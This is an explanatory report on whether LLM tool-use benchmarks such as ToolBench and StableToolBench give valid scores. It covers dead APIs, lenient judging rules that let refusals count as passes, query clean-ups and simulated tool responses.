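# Do benchmarks for LLM tool use measure what users need? Broken tools, LLM-written queries and the benchmarks that respond to them

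## How tool-use benchmarks work and what a valid score requires

A large language model (LLM) produces text, but on its own it cannot look up a forecast, change a calendar or issue a refund. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are software functions that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. A tool-use benchmark is a standard test of this skill, made up of a set of user requests, a set of tools and a rule for deciding whether the model handled each request correctly. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of requests that pass under this rule.

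Developers compare models by their pass rates, and companies use these figures to choose a model for their customers. Both assume that a model with a high pass rate will also do well on users' own tasks.

### How a model calls a tool

The developer describes each tool to the model in text. In *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, a tool definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a list of parameters, which are the tool's inputs. A weather tool might have the name get_weather and parameters for a city and a date. The model has only these descriptions to work from, so even a capable model can fail if one is vague. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets.

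Suppose a user writes, "If it's dry in Pittsburgh on Saturday, put a run in my calendar for 3 pm." The application sends the model this query, today's date and the two tool descriptions. The forecast is not in the model's training data, so the model should first output a tool call, which consists of the name get_weather and the arguments Pittsburgh and Saturday's date. The application, not the model, runs the function and sends the response (dry, 14 degrees) back to the model along with everything that came before. The model then produces a second call, to add_event, with the title "Run", the date and 3 pm. The application runs that too, the calendar service confirms the entry, and the model writes its final answer, telling the user that Saturday looks dry and the run is in the calendar.

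The application can repeat this loop for as many calls as the request needs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same process, except that some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines instead of the developer's. If the forecast had been rain, the correct run would have stopped after one call, without using the calendar. The right action often depends on what a tool has just returned, which makes tool use harder to score than a quiz.

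Many tools do little more than call an online service. A program calls such a service through an API (application programming interface), but in the benchmark literature "an API" usually means one callable function of a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to AI applications, and it doesn't change the model's part in the loop. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application sends the server a tools/list request to get the name, description and input format of every tool it offers, then a tools/call request to run one of them.

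### The parts of a benchmark

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a query, a starting state of the environment, a set of available tools and an expected outcome. For the Saturday run, the starting state is a calendar that is free at 3 pm and a dry forecast. The expected outcome, or ground truth, is whatever the benchmark treats as correct. A scorer takes the full record of the attempt, τ, which includes every call, every response and the final message, and returns pass or fail. The benchmark depends on the scorer's verdict, E(τ), matching H(τ), the verdict of an expert who has read the whole record, on every task.

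Benchmark builders can define the ground truth in several ways, each with a weakness. If they require a fixed list of calls, a model fails when it sensibly checks the calendar for clashes first. If they compare the final calendar with the expected one, any route to the right result passes, so a model can succeed by luck without checking the forecast. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), one of the early tool-use benchmarks, counted a call as correct if it performed the same database query or change as the annotated call and returned the same result. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run succeeded. It did not use a fixed solution path because the online services it used change over time and a request has too many possible solutions.

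### Why builders turned to online catalogues and LLM-written queries

Making these parts by hand is slow. Li and colleagues report that senior engineers spent 98 person-days building 73 APIs for API-Bank. Computer science students wrote the test dialogues, two people discussed how to annotate each one, and two more checked it, at an average cost of $8 per dialogue. The team then threw out 21.5% of the 400 dialogues. When it wanted many more APIs for a training set, the annotators could think of only 100.

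So for the training set Li and colleagues replaced the annotators with five ChatGPT agents working in sequence. The agents invented subject areas and APIs, wrote queries, made up the calls and responses, and checked the result. This cut the cost per dialogue from $8 to $0.10. People still produced the test dialogues in API-Bank. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar costs for two machine pipelines, $0.05 and $0.12 per accepted example of a query with its tool calls.

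A benchmark can also take its tools from an online catalogue. For their dataset, ToolBench, Qin and colleagues collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers list their services, and had ChatGPT write the requests. They valued the diversity this produced, the "minimal human supervision" it required and the ease of adding new APIs. They deliberately sampled a few APIs first and then prompted ChatGPT for requests that would involve them, rather than thinking up requests and looking for APIs to match. This order guarantees wide coverage of the catalogue. But it makes the requests depend on which APIs the catalogue contains, while a person starts with a need and may never learn which tools exist.

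Developers have reasons besides cost to test on LLM-written queries. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often cannot test on records of real use, because the records contain private or proprietary material or because a product that has not launched has too few of them. Benchmarks outside tool use also rely on generated items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences and found that 31.2% included items generated by LLMs, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

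### Validity and reliability

Bean and colleagues use "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is meant to measure (the "construct"). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs such as an LLM's capability, which can only be measured indirectly, with a person's height.

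*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies the psychologist Samuel Messick's account of validity to language systems. In this account, validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, not to the test itself, so the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one. For example, a test made of precise, fully specified queries may well show that a model writes well-formed tool calls. Concluding that the model will satisfy a company's customers requires two kinds of validity listed by Bean and colleagues, ecological validity (the test's relevance to real-world settings) and predictive validity (how well it forecasts later performance).

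Reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score, does not guarantee validity. An LLM judge that passes every politely worded answer will return nearly the same score each time, and several such judges will agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes this point about benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools) in general. If all the raters see the same distorted material, their agreement shows only that they share the distortion.

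### From "60%" to "it will serve our users"

A company can expect a model that passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks to handle about 60% of its customers' requests only if the tools responded during the test, the tasks were solvable, the queries resembled real requests in content and in the mix of request types, the scoring was accurate, and a rerun would give a similar score.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name parts of this chain. A benchmark has task validity when each task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability", and outcome validity when a passing result truly indicates success. Both are necessary, but neither requires the tasks to reflect what users ask for, so a benchmark could meet both conditions and consist of requests that nobody has ever made.

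If the model writes a correct call to add_event but the calendar service returns a server error, the scorer records a failure even though the service is at fault. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation. Services also break in ordinary life, and it is fair to test whether an assistant can cope. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) do this in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* by withholding tools on purpose, so they know which tools are missing and can measure whether the model notices. An accidental outage in a benchmark that assumes working tools does not measure this.

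A task can be unsolvable even when every tool works. Treviño and colleagues removed the city from queries such as "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?", which left the weather tool without a location to look up. In a conversation, the model could ask which city the user meant, but nobody can answer in a single-query test, so a model that sensibly asks may fail while one that guesses a city passes. A task is also unsolvable if the query concerns a flight and no available tool can check flights.

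LLM-written queries can contain more detail than real requests. An LLM might write "Retrieve the forecast for Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, on 12 December and create a calendar event titled Run at 15:00 if no rain is expected", where a person might type "ok to run sat afternoon? add it if so". The LLM's version supplies nearly every argument the tools need, whereas the person's leaves the model to work out the city, date and hour, or to ask. *ToolGrad* (2025) cites earlier work that found such mismatches between synthetic and human queries and added a step to rewrite the synthetic ones.

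The mix of queries can make a benchmark score misleading even if every query is realistic. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of weather requests and 30% of calendar requests. It scores 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If four in five of a company's customers ask about the weather and the rest want changes to their calendar, the same model succeeds 78% of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). If those proportions are reversed, it succeeds 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare the mix in a synthetic dataset with that in a real one using the total variation distance between their tool-usage shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This distance ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap, and is 0.3 between the benchmark's 50:50 mix and a customer base at 20:80.

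The scorer can also make mistakes. If the model enters the event as "Jog" and the ground truth has "Run", a scorer that requires an exact text match fails an attempt that any user would accept. Vaghasiya and colleagues define this as a false negative. A false positive occurs when, for example, the model's final message states that the run is in the calendar, the calendar is empty, and an LLM judge that reads only the message passes the attempt. The two kinds of error can cancel out. Ten wrong failures and ten wrong passes leave the 60% score unchanged, so a plausible score is not evidence that the individual verdicts are right. A second model with different habits may gain from false positives without losing from false negatives.

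Finally, a score should be repeatable. The same model might score 66% on a set of tasks on Tuesday and 54% on Wednesday because its output varies from run to run, a tool returns new live data, such as the current weather in Pittsburgh, or an LLM judge grades an identical record differently. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose running the test several times and reporting the mean, the standard deviation and the spread, Δ = max(S) − min(S), where S is the set of scores. With a spread of 12 points, a single run cannot establish that a model at 65% is better than one at 60%. Benchmark builders can reduce the variation by freezing the environment. The API-Bank engineers recorded the search results for every test query at one moment and wrote them into the tool, and Zhu and colleagues recommend frozen environments generally. However, a frozen search engine no longer behaves like the one that users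 will meet.

Caban tries to express how such faults accumulate in a formula, V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors are the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users (language models that play the customer in some multi-turn tests) and of the judging. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% of the valid signal. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is best treated as a rough guide because "valid signal" has no agreed unit. But the weaker claim behind it, that better scoring cannot fix a result based on bad tasks, is sound.

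### Three senses of "real"

Descriptions of these benchmarks often use the word "real", which can mean at least three separate things: that someone offers the tool outside the benchmark, that calls made during the test reach working software and return its response, or that a user actually sent the query.

A real-world API can be listed in an online marketplace and still return an error to every call. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this in their comparison of datasets, which has separate rows for whether the APIs are real-world ones and whether the calls and responses are real. The APIs in API-Bank's test do run, but engineers wrote them for the benchmark. The benchmark's criterion of "API authenticity" requires only that names, definitions and parameters closely resemble those of real-world APIs.

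A benchmark with real tools can still have queries that did not come from users. Treviño and colleagues collected 906 public tools and checked that each one executed and passed its tests, but GPT-4o wrote the original queries, which human reviewers then checked for coherence. Human-written queries can also be artificial, because for part of the API-Bank test set the annotators received randomly chosen APIs and had to imagine a query that those APIs could resolve. The label "human-like" is even weaker evidence of real use. *HumanMCP* (2026) offers queries in that style for 2,800 tools, but a pipeline of models playing different personas produced them. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) used human annotators to align its tasks with real users' behaviour, and lists as a limitation that this restricts how large the dataset can grow.

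## ToolBench: dead tools and unsolvable tasks counted as passes

ToolBench, the dataset that Qin and colleagues built from the RapidAPI marketplace, has real tools in the first of these senses, since developers offer them to the public. Within months of its release in July 2023, many of the tools no longer responded, and the benchmark's scoring rule counted some of the resulting failures as passes. The pass rates that researchers published in 2023 and 2024 are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that age, so they are out of date as measures of ability. How those rates were produced still matters because researchers continue to use ToolBench's tools and queries.

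### Building the benchmark

Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI. They called the APIs and discarded those that failed, responded slowly or returned error messages or raw web-page code. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, less than a third of what they had collected. Developers could still change or withdraw the remaining APIs later.

The team gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) the documentation of a few sampled APIs and three examples written by human experts, and prompted it to write ten "varied, innovative, and detailed user queries". The I1 queries each concern a single tool. For the I2 queries, the team sampled two to five tools from one RapidAPI category, such as sports or finance. For the I3 queries, it sampled them from one "collection", a narrower grouping of services with a common feature.

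Several rules in the prompt make the queries unlike ordinary requests. Every query had to use more than one API, and the last three of each ten had to be "complex and lengthy". ChatGPT also had to put every required input into the query, making up IP addresses, locations and company names if needed. In the prompt's example of a good multi-tool query, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and asks for cat facts and basketball news as inspiration, as well as a hotel in downtown Houston for the party. It is hard to imagine anyone making this request except to use a cat-facts service, a basketball service and a hotel service together. Two of the three hotel APIs in the example are labeled "Deprecated".

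Made-up inputs can also make a task unsolvable, because no tool can look up a web page that doesn't exist. The team removed queries for which ChatGPT had listed APIs outside the sample, but didn't check whether the remaining tasks could be completed. The instructions for *StableToolBench*, a later repair of the benchmark, say that the original queries were "curated without considering the solvability" (quoted from the copy in Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue).

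The process produced nearly 200,000 queries. ChatGPT then searched for a sequence of calls that would complete each one, and the team kept the 126,486 successful query-solution pairs as training data. The test set has 1,100 queries, split into five groups of 200 and one group, I3, of 100.

### What counted as a pass in 2023

Qin and colleagues compared two ways of running a model. In the first, which later papers on ToolBench label chain-of-thought, the model follows a single line of reasoning and calls, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. In the second, depth-first search, the model can abandon a line of calls, return to an earlier point and try something else. Switching from the first method to the second raised ChatGPT's average pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8% and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%. They concluded that search was clearly superior.

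ChatGPT also judged the runs, giving at least four verdicts on each, and the majority verdict counted. It first had to decide whether the task was solvable, which required only that at least one of the supplied tools was potentially helpful. A run on a solvable task passed if the final answer resolved the query, or if the model had tried all the tools, received nothing useful and then given up or apologised. A run on an unsolvable task passed if the model gave up or refused, and failed if it invented an answer.

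These criteria are defensible as a test of a model's conduct, since an honest refusal is the best response to an impossible request. But the pass rate counts justified refusals together with completed tasks, so a model whose tools were all dead could, in principle, score 100%. A company therefore cannot use the pass rate to tell how many customers would get what they asked for.

The team checked the judge against human annotators and found 87.1% agreement on passes. That is evidence about how well ChatGPT applied the criteria, but not about whether an apology should count as a pass.

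### Fewer than half the calls succeed

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how many of ToolBench's APIs still worked. They had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs and sorted the responses by keyword into successful, unavailable and unauthorised. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was unavailable, and some because they were unauthorised, even though the team used the access key that ToolBench gives its users.

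Some of the remaining 55.6% of calls failed for reasons other than dead services. A model wrote the calls, so some may have had wrong arguments, and some errors came from faulty processing of the stored documentation, which the team later fixed. The 44.4% is best read as the share of calls that worked for someone running the benchmark at the time.

To test how broken tools affect scores, Guo and colleagues made 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools return an error message. Pass rates fell considerably as more tools failed. Two laboratories that test the same model in different months may therefore get different scores because different services are running.

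They also tried to reproduce the published results on the first test group, 200 single-tool tasks known as I1-Instruction. Using ToolBench's own settings, they ran GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, a small open model that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench, each with and without search. All four pass rates were lower than the published ones.

The 2023 paper gives ChatGPT 41.5% on this group without search and 54.5% with it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test three times in February 2024, scores ranged from 31.5% to 37.5% without search and from 46.5% to 55.0% with it. The drop is clear without search but not with it, where the best repeat roughly matches the 2023 score. The repeats also vary by 6 points without search and 8.5 with it, which is too much to reliably compare models of similar strength.

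### Identical tasks, different verdicts

The scorer was also unstable, so dead tools are only part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues used a later version, ToolEval2, and describe a more lenient rule than the one in the 2023 paper. The judge, again GPT-3.5, gives one verdict on the task and another on the answer, which combine as follows.

| Verdict on the task | Answer solved | Answer unsolved | Answer unsure |
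|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Pass | Fail | Random |
| Unsure | Pass | Random | Random |
| Unsolvable | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the bottom row, where the judge has called the task unsolvable, any answer passes, even an invented one that would have failed under the 2023 criteria.

The published counts for GPT-3.5 on the 200 tasks show how much depends on that row.

| Run | Tasks called unsolvable | Tasks called unsure | Answers called solved | Answers called unsure | Pass rate |
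|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought 1 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0% |
| Chain-of-thought 2 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5% |
| Chain-of-thought 3 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5% |
| Depth-first search 1 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5% |
| Depth-first search 2 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5% |
| Depth-first search 3 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0% |

In its first run, chain-of-thought passed 66 of 200 tasks (33.0%), although the judge considered only 19 answers solved. Depth-first search passed 101 tasks (50.5%), with 17 answers solved. Search gained 35 passes despite solving two fewer tasks, as the number of tasks the judge called unsolvable rose from 23 to 68. If only solved answers had counted, chain-of-thought would have scored 9.5% and search 8.5%.

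Averages over three runs show the same pattern. Search passed about 33 more tasks than chain-of-thought, but the number of solved answers rose by just over one. Almost all of the apparent gain came from the judge calling about 30 more tasks unsolvable. Both methods were given the same 200 tasks, so the number of unsolvable ones should have been the same.

The lowest count of unsolvable tasks under search (54) is well above the highest under chain-of-thought (40). Random mistakes by the judge would affect both methods alike, so something that differs between the methods probably influenced the verdicts. What it was can't be determined from the counts.

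The counts also don't add up exactly. In the first chain-of-thought run, the unsolvable tasks, the solved answers and every unsure verdict add up to at most 23 + 19 + 9 + 11 = 62 passes, four fewer than the 66 reported. The second run has at most 61, compared with 63 reported. Perhaps the pass rates come from repeated judging and the counts from a single round. Either way, the discrepancy is far too small to explain a gap of 35 tasks.

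Guo and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was not good enough to act as a judge. Measured against labels from three human annotators, it was right on 65% of 100 tasks and 68% of 50 answers, while GPT-4 Turbo was right on 80% and 74%. The counts of solved answers are therefore also rough, but they show no sign that search solved more tasks in this group.

### How randomly chosen tools scored 99%

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, found a way to inflate the pass rate almost without limit. AnyTool is a system built on GPT-4 that searches all 16,000 or so APIs for ones that might help with a query. ToolBench has a setting for such systems, in which a retriever (a component that picks tools from the catalogue) supplies the model with its tools. The judge then decides whether the query is solvable with the tools that the retriever picked. Du and colleagues write the pass rate as

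R = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved),

where each term is a number of queries.

In this setting, retrieving worse tools can raise the pass rate. If a user asks for a weather forecast and the retriever returns a recipe service and a currency converter, the judge correctly labels the query non-solvable with those tools, which counts as a pass. When Du and colleagues chose APIs at random for every query, the pass rate was 99.0%.

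They replaced the formula with R = solved / (solved + unsolved), which drops the verdict on whether the task is solvable. This is fair only if every query in the test can be solved with tools in the catalogue, so they also reviewed the queries by hand.

Their criticism casts doubt on one of the findings from 2023. Qin and colleagues reported that ToolLLaMA did slightly better with APIs chosen by their retriever (67.3%) than with the APIs for which ChatGPT had written the queries (66.7%). They took this as evidence that the retriever had found better substitutes. They may be right, since the marketplace has many similar services. But under the old rule irrelevant tools could also raise the score, and the pass rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

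Du and colleagues reran the same combination of ToolLLaMA, retriever and search on the unfiltered queries and measured 20.4%, down from 67.3%. The new formula is only part of the reason for the drop, since they also used GPT-4 as the judge and the services themselves may have changed since the first test.

Their results also allow a fairer comparison of depth-first search with chain-of-thought. With only solved answers counted, GPT-3.5 scored 37.5% with chain-of-thought and 39.1% with search on the I1-Instruction queries that passed their review, a difference of about two queries. Over all six groups, its score rose from 28.3% to 33.5% with search. Search seems to help, but by about 5 points instead of the 25 reported in 2023.

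### Three attempts to clean up the test set

Du and colleagues removed queries that lacked essential information, such as a phone number or the identity of "my friend", and queries with fake inputs, such as non-existent web addresses. They also removed some that a model might well be able to answer. These included queries that named a particular API, because real users rarely do this and it is unclear whether a solution with a different API should count. They also included requests too broad to grade, such as one for information about popular films on a certain site. Du and colleagues kept 632 of the 1,100 queries.

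Guo and colleagues had three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2, judge whether each task was solvable, and kept 765 of the 1,100 tasks. According to their paper, "more than two" of the three models had to agree, which would mean all of them, but the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces describe a majority vote. The models did not have to check whether the tools worked, because the team replaced dead tools with simulated ones.

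The vote could be wrong. The three models' verdicts on solvability matched human labels 80%, 82% and 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority verdict would be right about 87% of the time and wrong on roughly one task in eight. Models trained on similar text probably misread some of the same tasks, so the true error rate may be higher.

For *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted real responses because the quality of simulated ones could affect a model's performance. They had GPT-4o write a call for each tool and ignored failures caused by wrong parameters or tool names. A tool counted as broken if its response contained a message such as "404", "unauthorized" or "disabled for your subscription". Of 3,225 tools, 1,067 worked. They kept only the 212 of 1,200 queries whose tools all worked. The paper does not explain why its starting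 total of queries is 100 higher than the other teams'.

So few queries survived because all of a query's tools had to work, and about 33% of the tools passed. If tools failed independently of one another, a query with one tool would survive 33% of the time and a query with three tools less than 4% of the time (0.33³). The filter therefore removes multi-tool queries much more often than single-tool ones, so a model's score on the remaining 212 reflects an easier mix of tasks in that respect.

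For the other two clean-ups, the teams published the numbers kept in each group.

| Test group | Original queries | Kept by manual review | Kept by three-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Instruction | 200 | 115 | 163 |
| I1-Tool | 200 | 132 | 158 |
| I1-Category | 200 | 142 | 153 |
| I2-Instruction | 200 | 107 | 106 |
| I2-Category | 200 | 98 | 124 |
| I3-Instruction | 100 | 38 | 61 |
| Total | 1,100 | 632 | 765 |

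The human reviewers were stricter overall, but the difference varied by group. The two methods kept almost the same number of I2-Instruction queries, though not necessarily the same ones, and differed by 48 queries on I1-Instruction. That group was the most solvable by the models' judgments but the least solvable of the three single-tool groups by the reviewers'.

Much of the disagreement comes from the criteria. The manual review looked for defects in a query's wording and inputs, while the 2025 clean-up mainly checked whether the query's tools responded, so a query could reasonably pass one and fail the other. The manual review also considered realism, removing queries that named a particular API, whereas the other two clean-ups tested only for solvable tasks or working tools. Later audits have measured the rate of errors in ToolBench's queries.

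### Three scores for the same model

After the clean-ups, a result "on ToolBench" could come from any of several tests. The pass rates below are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with depth-first search. In all three set-ups, the models received the tools that came with each query, without using a retriever.

| Set-up | Queries | Tools | Do unsolvable tasks pass? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
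| Original, 2023 | 1,100 | Live | Yes, unless the answer is invented | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Manual review, 2024 | 632 | Live | No | 33.5% | 38.9% |
| Three-model vote, 2024 | 765 | Live, stored or simulated | No | 63.0% | 58.5% |

GPT-4's score ranges from 38.9% to 71.1% across the three set-ups. A reader who took the first figure from one paper and the second from another could mistake a change in the test for a large advance. The ranking of the two models also changes, with GPT-4 leading by 5 or 6 points in two set-ups and trailing by 4.5 in the third. The exact model versions may differ between papers, which adds to the uncertainty.

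The choice of queries can also change the gap between two systems in the same paper. On the unfiltered queries, Du and colleagues measured 44.8% for AnyTool and 32.2% for GPT-4 with the 2023 retriever. On the queries they kept, AnyTool rose to 58.2% but GPT-4 fell slightly to 31.8%, although removing unsolvable queries ought to help both systems. AnyTool's lead grew from 12.6 to 26.4 points.

The I3 results may explain why it didn't. GPT-4 with the 2023 retriever was judged to have solved 8 of the 100 original queries and 1 of the 38 that remained. Unless the outcomes changed between runs, at least seven of the removed queries had been judged solved. Some of these may have been answerable but rejected by the reviewers for being too broad or for naming an API, and the judge may have wrongly passed others.

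The averages all give the six groups equal weight regardless of size, so after the manual review, one query in the I3 group moves the overall average by 0.44 points, nearly four times as much as one query in I1-Category. A fair comparison between two systems on ToolBench requires the same queries, the same tools in the same condition, the same judge and the same formula. The live services have changed since 2023, so nobody can now rerun the original test on a new model and compare the result with the old scores.

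### ToolBench in 2026

According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue entry from autumn 2026, ToolBench's public repository had 5,761 stars (bookmarks from users), 167 open issues and no code changes in the previous year.

Researchers still use ToolBench. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on checking tool calls, describes it as "a widely adopted benchmark and data source", and *ToolOmni* (2026) presents its 16,464 APIs as a true open-world environment. The large catalogue is useful for testing whether a system can find the right tool among thousands, since that requires only the tool descriptions. It is much weaker evidence that the system can complete tasks with live services, unless the researchers first check which services respond.

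Some evaluations based on ToolBench don't call the tools at all. EvalScope's *ToolBench-Static*, part of a Chinese-language evaluation package, compares the model's output on 2,369 test items with stored correct answers, so outages don't affect its scores. But it can't show whether a different sequence of calls would also have satisfied the request, or how the model would respond to an unexpected result.

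Others train on ToolBench and test on a repaired version. *ParaTool* (2026) stores knowledge of each tool in a small set of extra model parameters, so the model doesn't need to read the tool's documentation. Yu, Meng and colleagues trained it on queries from ToolBench's training set, with solutions by GPT-4o, and tested it on the 765 tasks that remained after the three-model vote. They report a relative improvement of 9.71% in pass rate over methods that put the documentation in the prompt. This comparison is sounder than one between separate papers because it uses the same tasks and scorer for both kinds of method, but it still relies on queries that ChatGPT wrote in 2023.

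## StableToolBench: replacing broken tools with simulated ones

Xiong and colleagues dropped every ToolBench task that needed a broken tool. Guo and colleagues kept far more of the tasks by routing the model's tool calls through a program that almost always returns a response. If the program has no stored response and the live service fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response. This happens often, since fewer than half of the calls to ToolBench's APIs succeeded.

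### The virtual API server

The team calls this program a virtual API server. When a model calls a tool, the server works through four steps:

1. It searches a cache (a store of earlier responses) for an entry with the same category, tool, API name and arguments. If there is one, it returns the stored response.
2. If there isn't, it calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
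3. If the real call fails, it sends GPT-4 Turbo the API's documentation, the arguments and up to five earlier calls from the cache, and returns the response that GPT-4 Turbo writes.
4. It saves the new response in the cache, whether real or simulated.

Suppose a model asks a weather API for the forecast in Pittsburgh on 12 December, but the service has closed down and the cache has no entry for that request. The cache does have forecasts for Boston and Denver from when the service worked, so GPT-4 Turbo receives these as examples and writes a forecast in the same format, "dry, 9 degrees". The server returns this forecast and saves it. Every later model that sends the same arguments gets the same forecast, which keeps the test constant. But if a model writes "Pittsburgh, PA", its arguments don't match the saved entry, so GPT-4 Turbo writes a new forecast, which could be for rain.

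StableToolBench prompts GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and give a response with "practical content", and to use its own judgment if the stored examples are mostly error messages. A call with a misspelt city or an impossible date may therefore return useful-looking data even though the real service would have rejected the call.

The cache covers far more calls from systems that have run before than from new ones. At first it held only ToolBench's released call history, which covered less than 12% of the calls in new runs. By 12 February 2024 it had grown to 164,980 responses, 83% of them from the team's own experiments. The next day, the team reran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found about 97% of their calls in the cache, compared with 76% to 91% for newer versions of the two models. An earlier version of the cache, which lacked only the last 8% of entries, covered about 35% of calls for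 all of these models. Those last entries probably came from earlier runs of the same systems, so coverage for a model new to the benchmark is likely to be much closer to 35%.

### Solvable pass rate and solvable win rate

Three models had already voted on which tasks were solvable, so the judge, now GPT-4 Turbo, only labels each answer as solved, unsolved or unsure. An answer can no longer pass because its task was judged "unsolvable", as any answer could in ToolBench. The solvable pass rate (SoPR) is the average credit per task.

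According to both the paper and the project page by Guo and colleagues, a solved answer earns 1 point, an unsolved answer 0.5 and an unsure one 0. The last two values are almost certainly the wrong way round. With these weights, a model that failed every task would score 50% as long as the judge was sure of each failure. ToolLLaMA's published 25.2% on one test group would require the judge to have been unsure about at least 49.6% of the answers. When GPT-3.5 judged ToolBench runs, it was unsure about only 10 to 21 answers in 200. In *CodeTool* (2025), which refines the judge's prompt, "unsure" includes answers that solve part of the query, and half a point makes sense for those. The intended formula is therefore probably

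SoPR = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / all tasks.

The solvable win rate (SoWR) compares a system with a fixed opponent, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought, on each task. If only one of them solves the task, it wins. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer, even if both failed. A system can therefore have a high win rate without solving many tasks. GPT-4 Turbo with chain-of-thought won 71.3% of its comparisons with a pass rate of 53.1%, while GPT-3.5 with depth-first search won 64.7% with a pass rate of 63.0%. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured its own answers. Its choices matched human labels on 78% of 50 comparisons.

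Later papers differ in how they calculate the win rate. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) allows ties and counts each as half a win. On the 124 I2-Category tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had 32 wins, 62 losses and 30 ties, which gives a win rate of 37.9% under this rule and 25.8% if only outright wins count.

### Disabling tools on purpose

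Pass rates had fallen considerably when Guo and colleagues disabled tools. They repeated the test with the server running and sent calls to disabled tools straight to the simulator. The table shows the average solvable pass rates over all six test groups.

| System | None disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), chain-of-thought | 49.1% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), search | 68.1% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
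| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 55.4% | 55.5% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4, search | 69.7% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), chain-of-thought | 52.1% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), search | 69.9% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, search | 73.2% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.2% |

No score moved by more than 1.9 points when half of the working tools were disabled. The largest change in the table is a rise of 3.5 points.

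The test was milder than disabling 50% of the APIs sounds, because more than half were already failing. Disabling half of the rest raised the share of failing APIs from about 56% to about 78%, so the server was already replacing most of them before the test. The two versions of the experiment also used different tasks, with one group of tasks without the server and six with it.

The scores are stable but not necessarily correct. A judge that cannot check the weather in Pittsburgh will accept an answer based on an invented forecast as readily as one based on a real forecast.

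### Could people tell the difference?

For 70 working APIs, the team also showed three annotators a description of the API and a real and a simulated response to the same call. The annotators judged which response looked more real overall, which followed the documented format more closely and which better answered the request. They often called it a tie, but when they did choose, they tended to pick the simulated response as more realistic. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a person judged that 90% followed the documentation reasonably well and 6% did not, and was unsure about the rest.

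These tests measure whether a response is plausible, and an annotator with only a description of the API can't tell if a temperature is wrong. Guo and colleagues accept this because, in their view, a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. A reasonable temperature is enough to test whether a model picks the right tool and uses the response sensibly, but not whether a user would have received correct information.

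### The case for simulation and the case against

Simulated tools let two laboratories run nearly the same test months apart. Simulation also keeps many of the multi-tool tasks that Xiong and colleagues' filter removes.

StableToolBench does less to avoid access keys and fees. According to Guo and colleagues' instructions, the GPT-4 version of the server needs an OpenAI key and, for live calls, a ToolBench key. They also say whom to contact if the ToolBench key is slow to arrive. In the paper, they acknowledge that the cost of using GPT-4 as both simulator and judge is a limitation.

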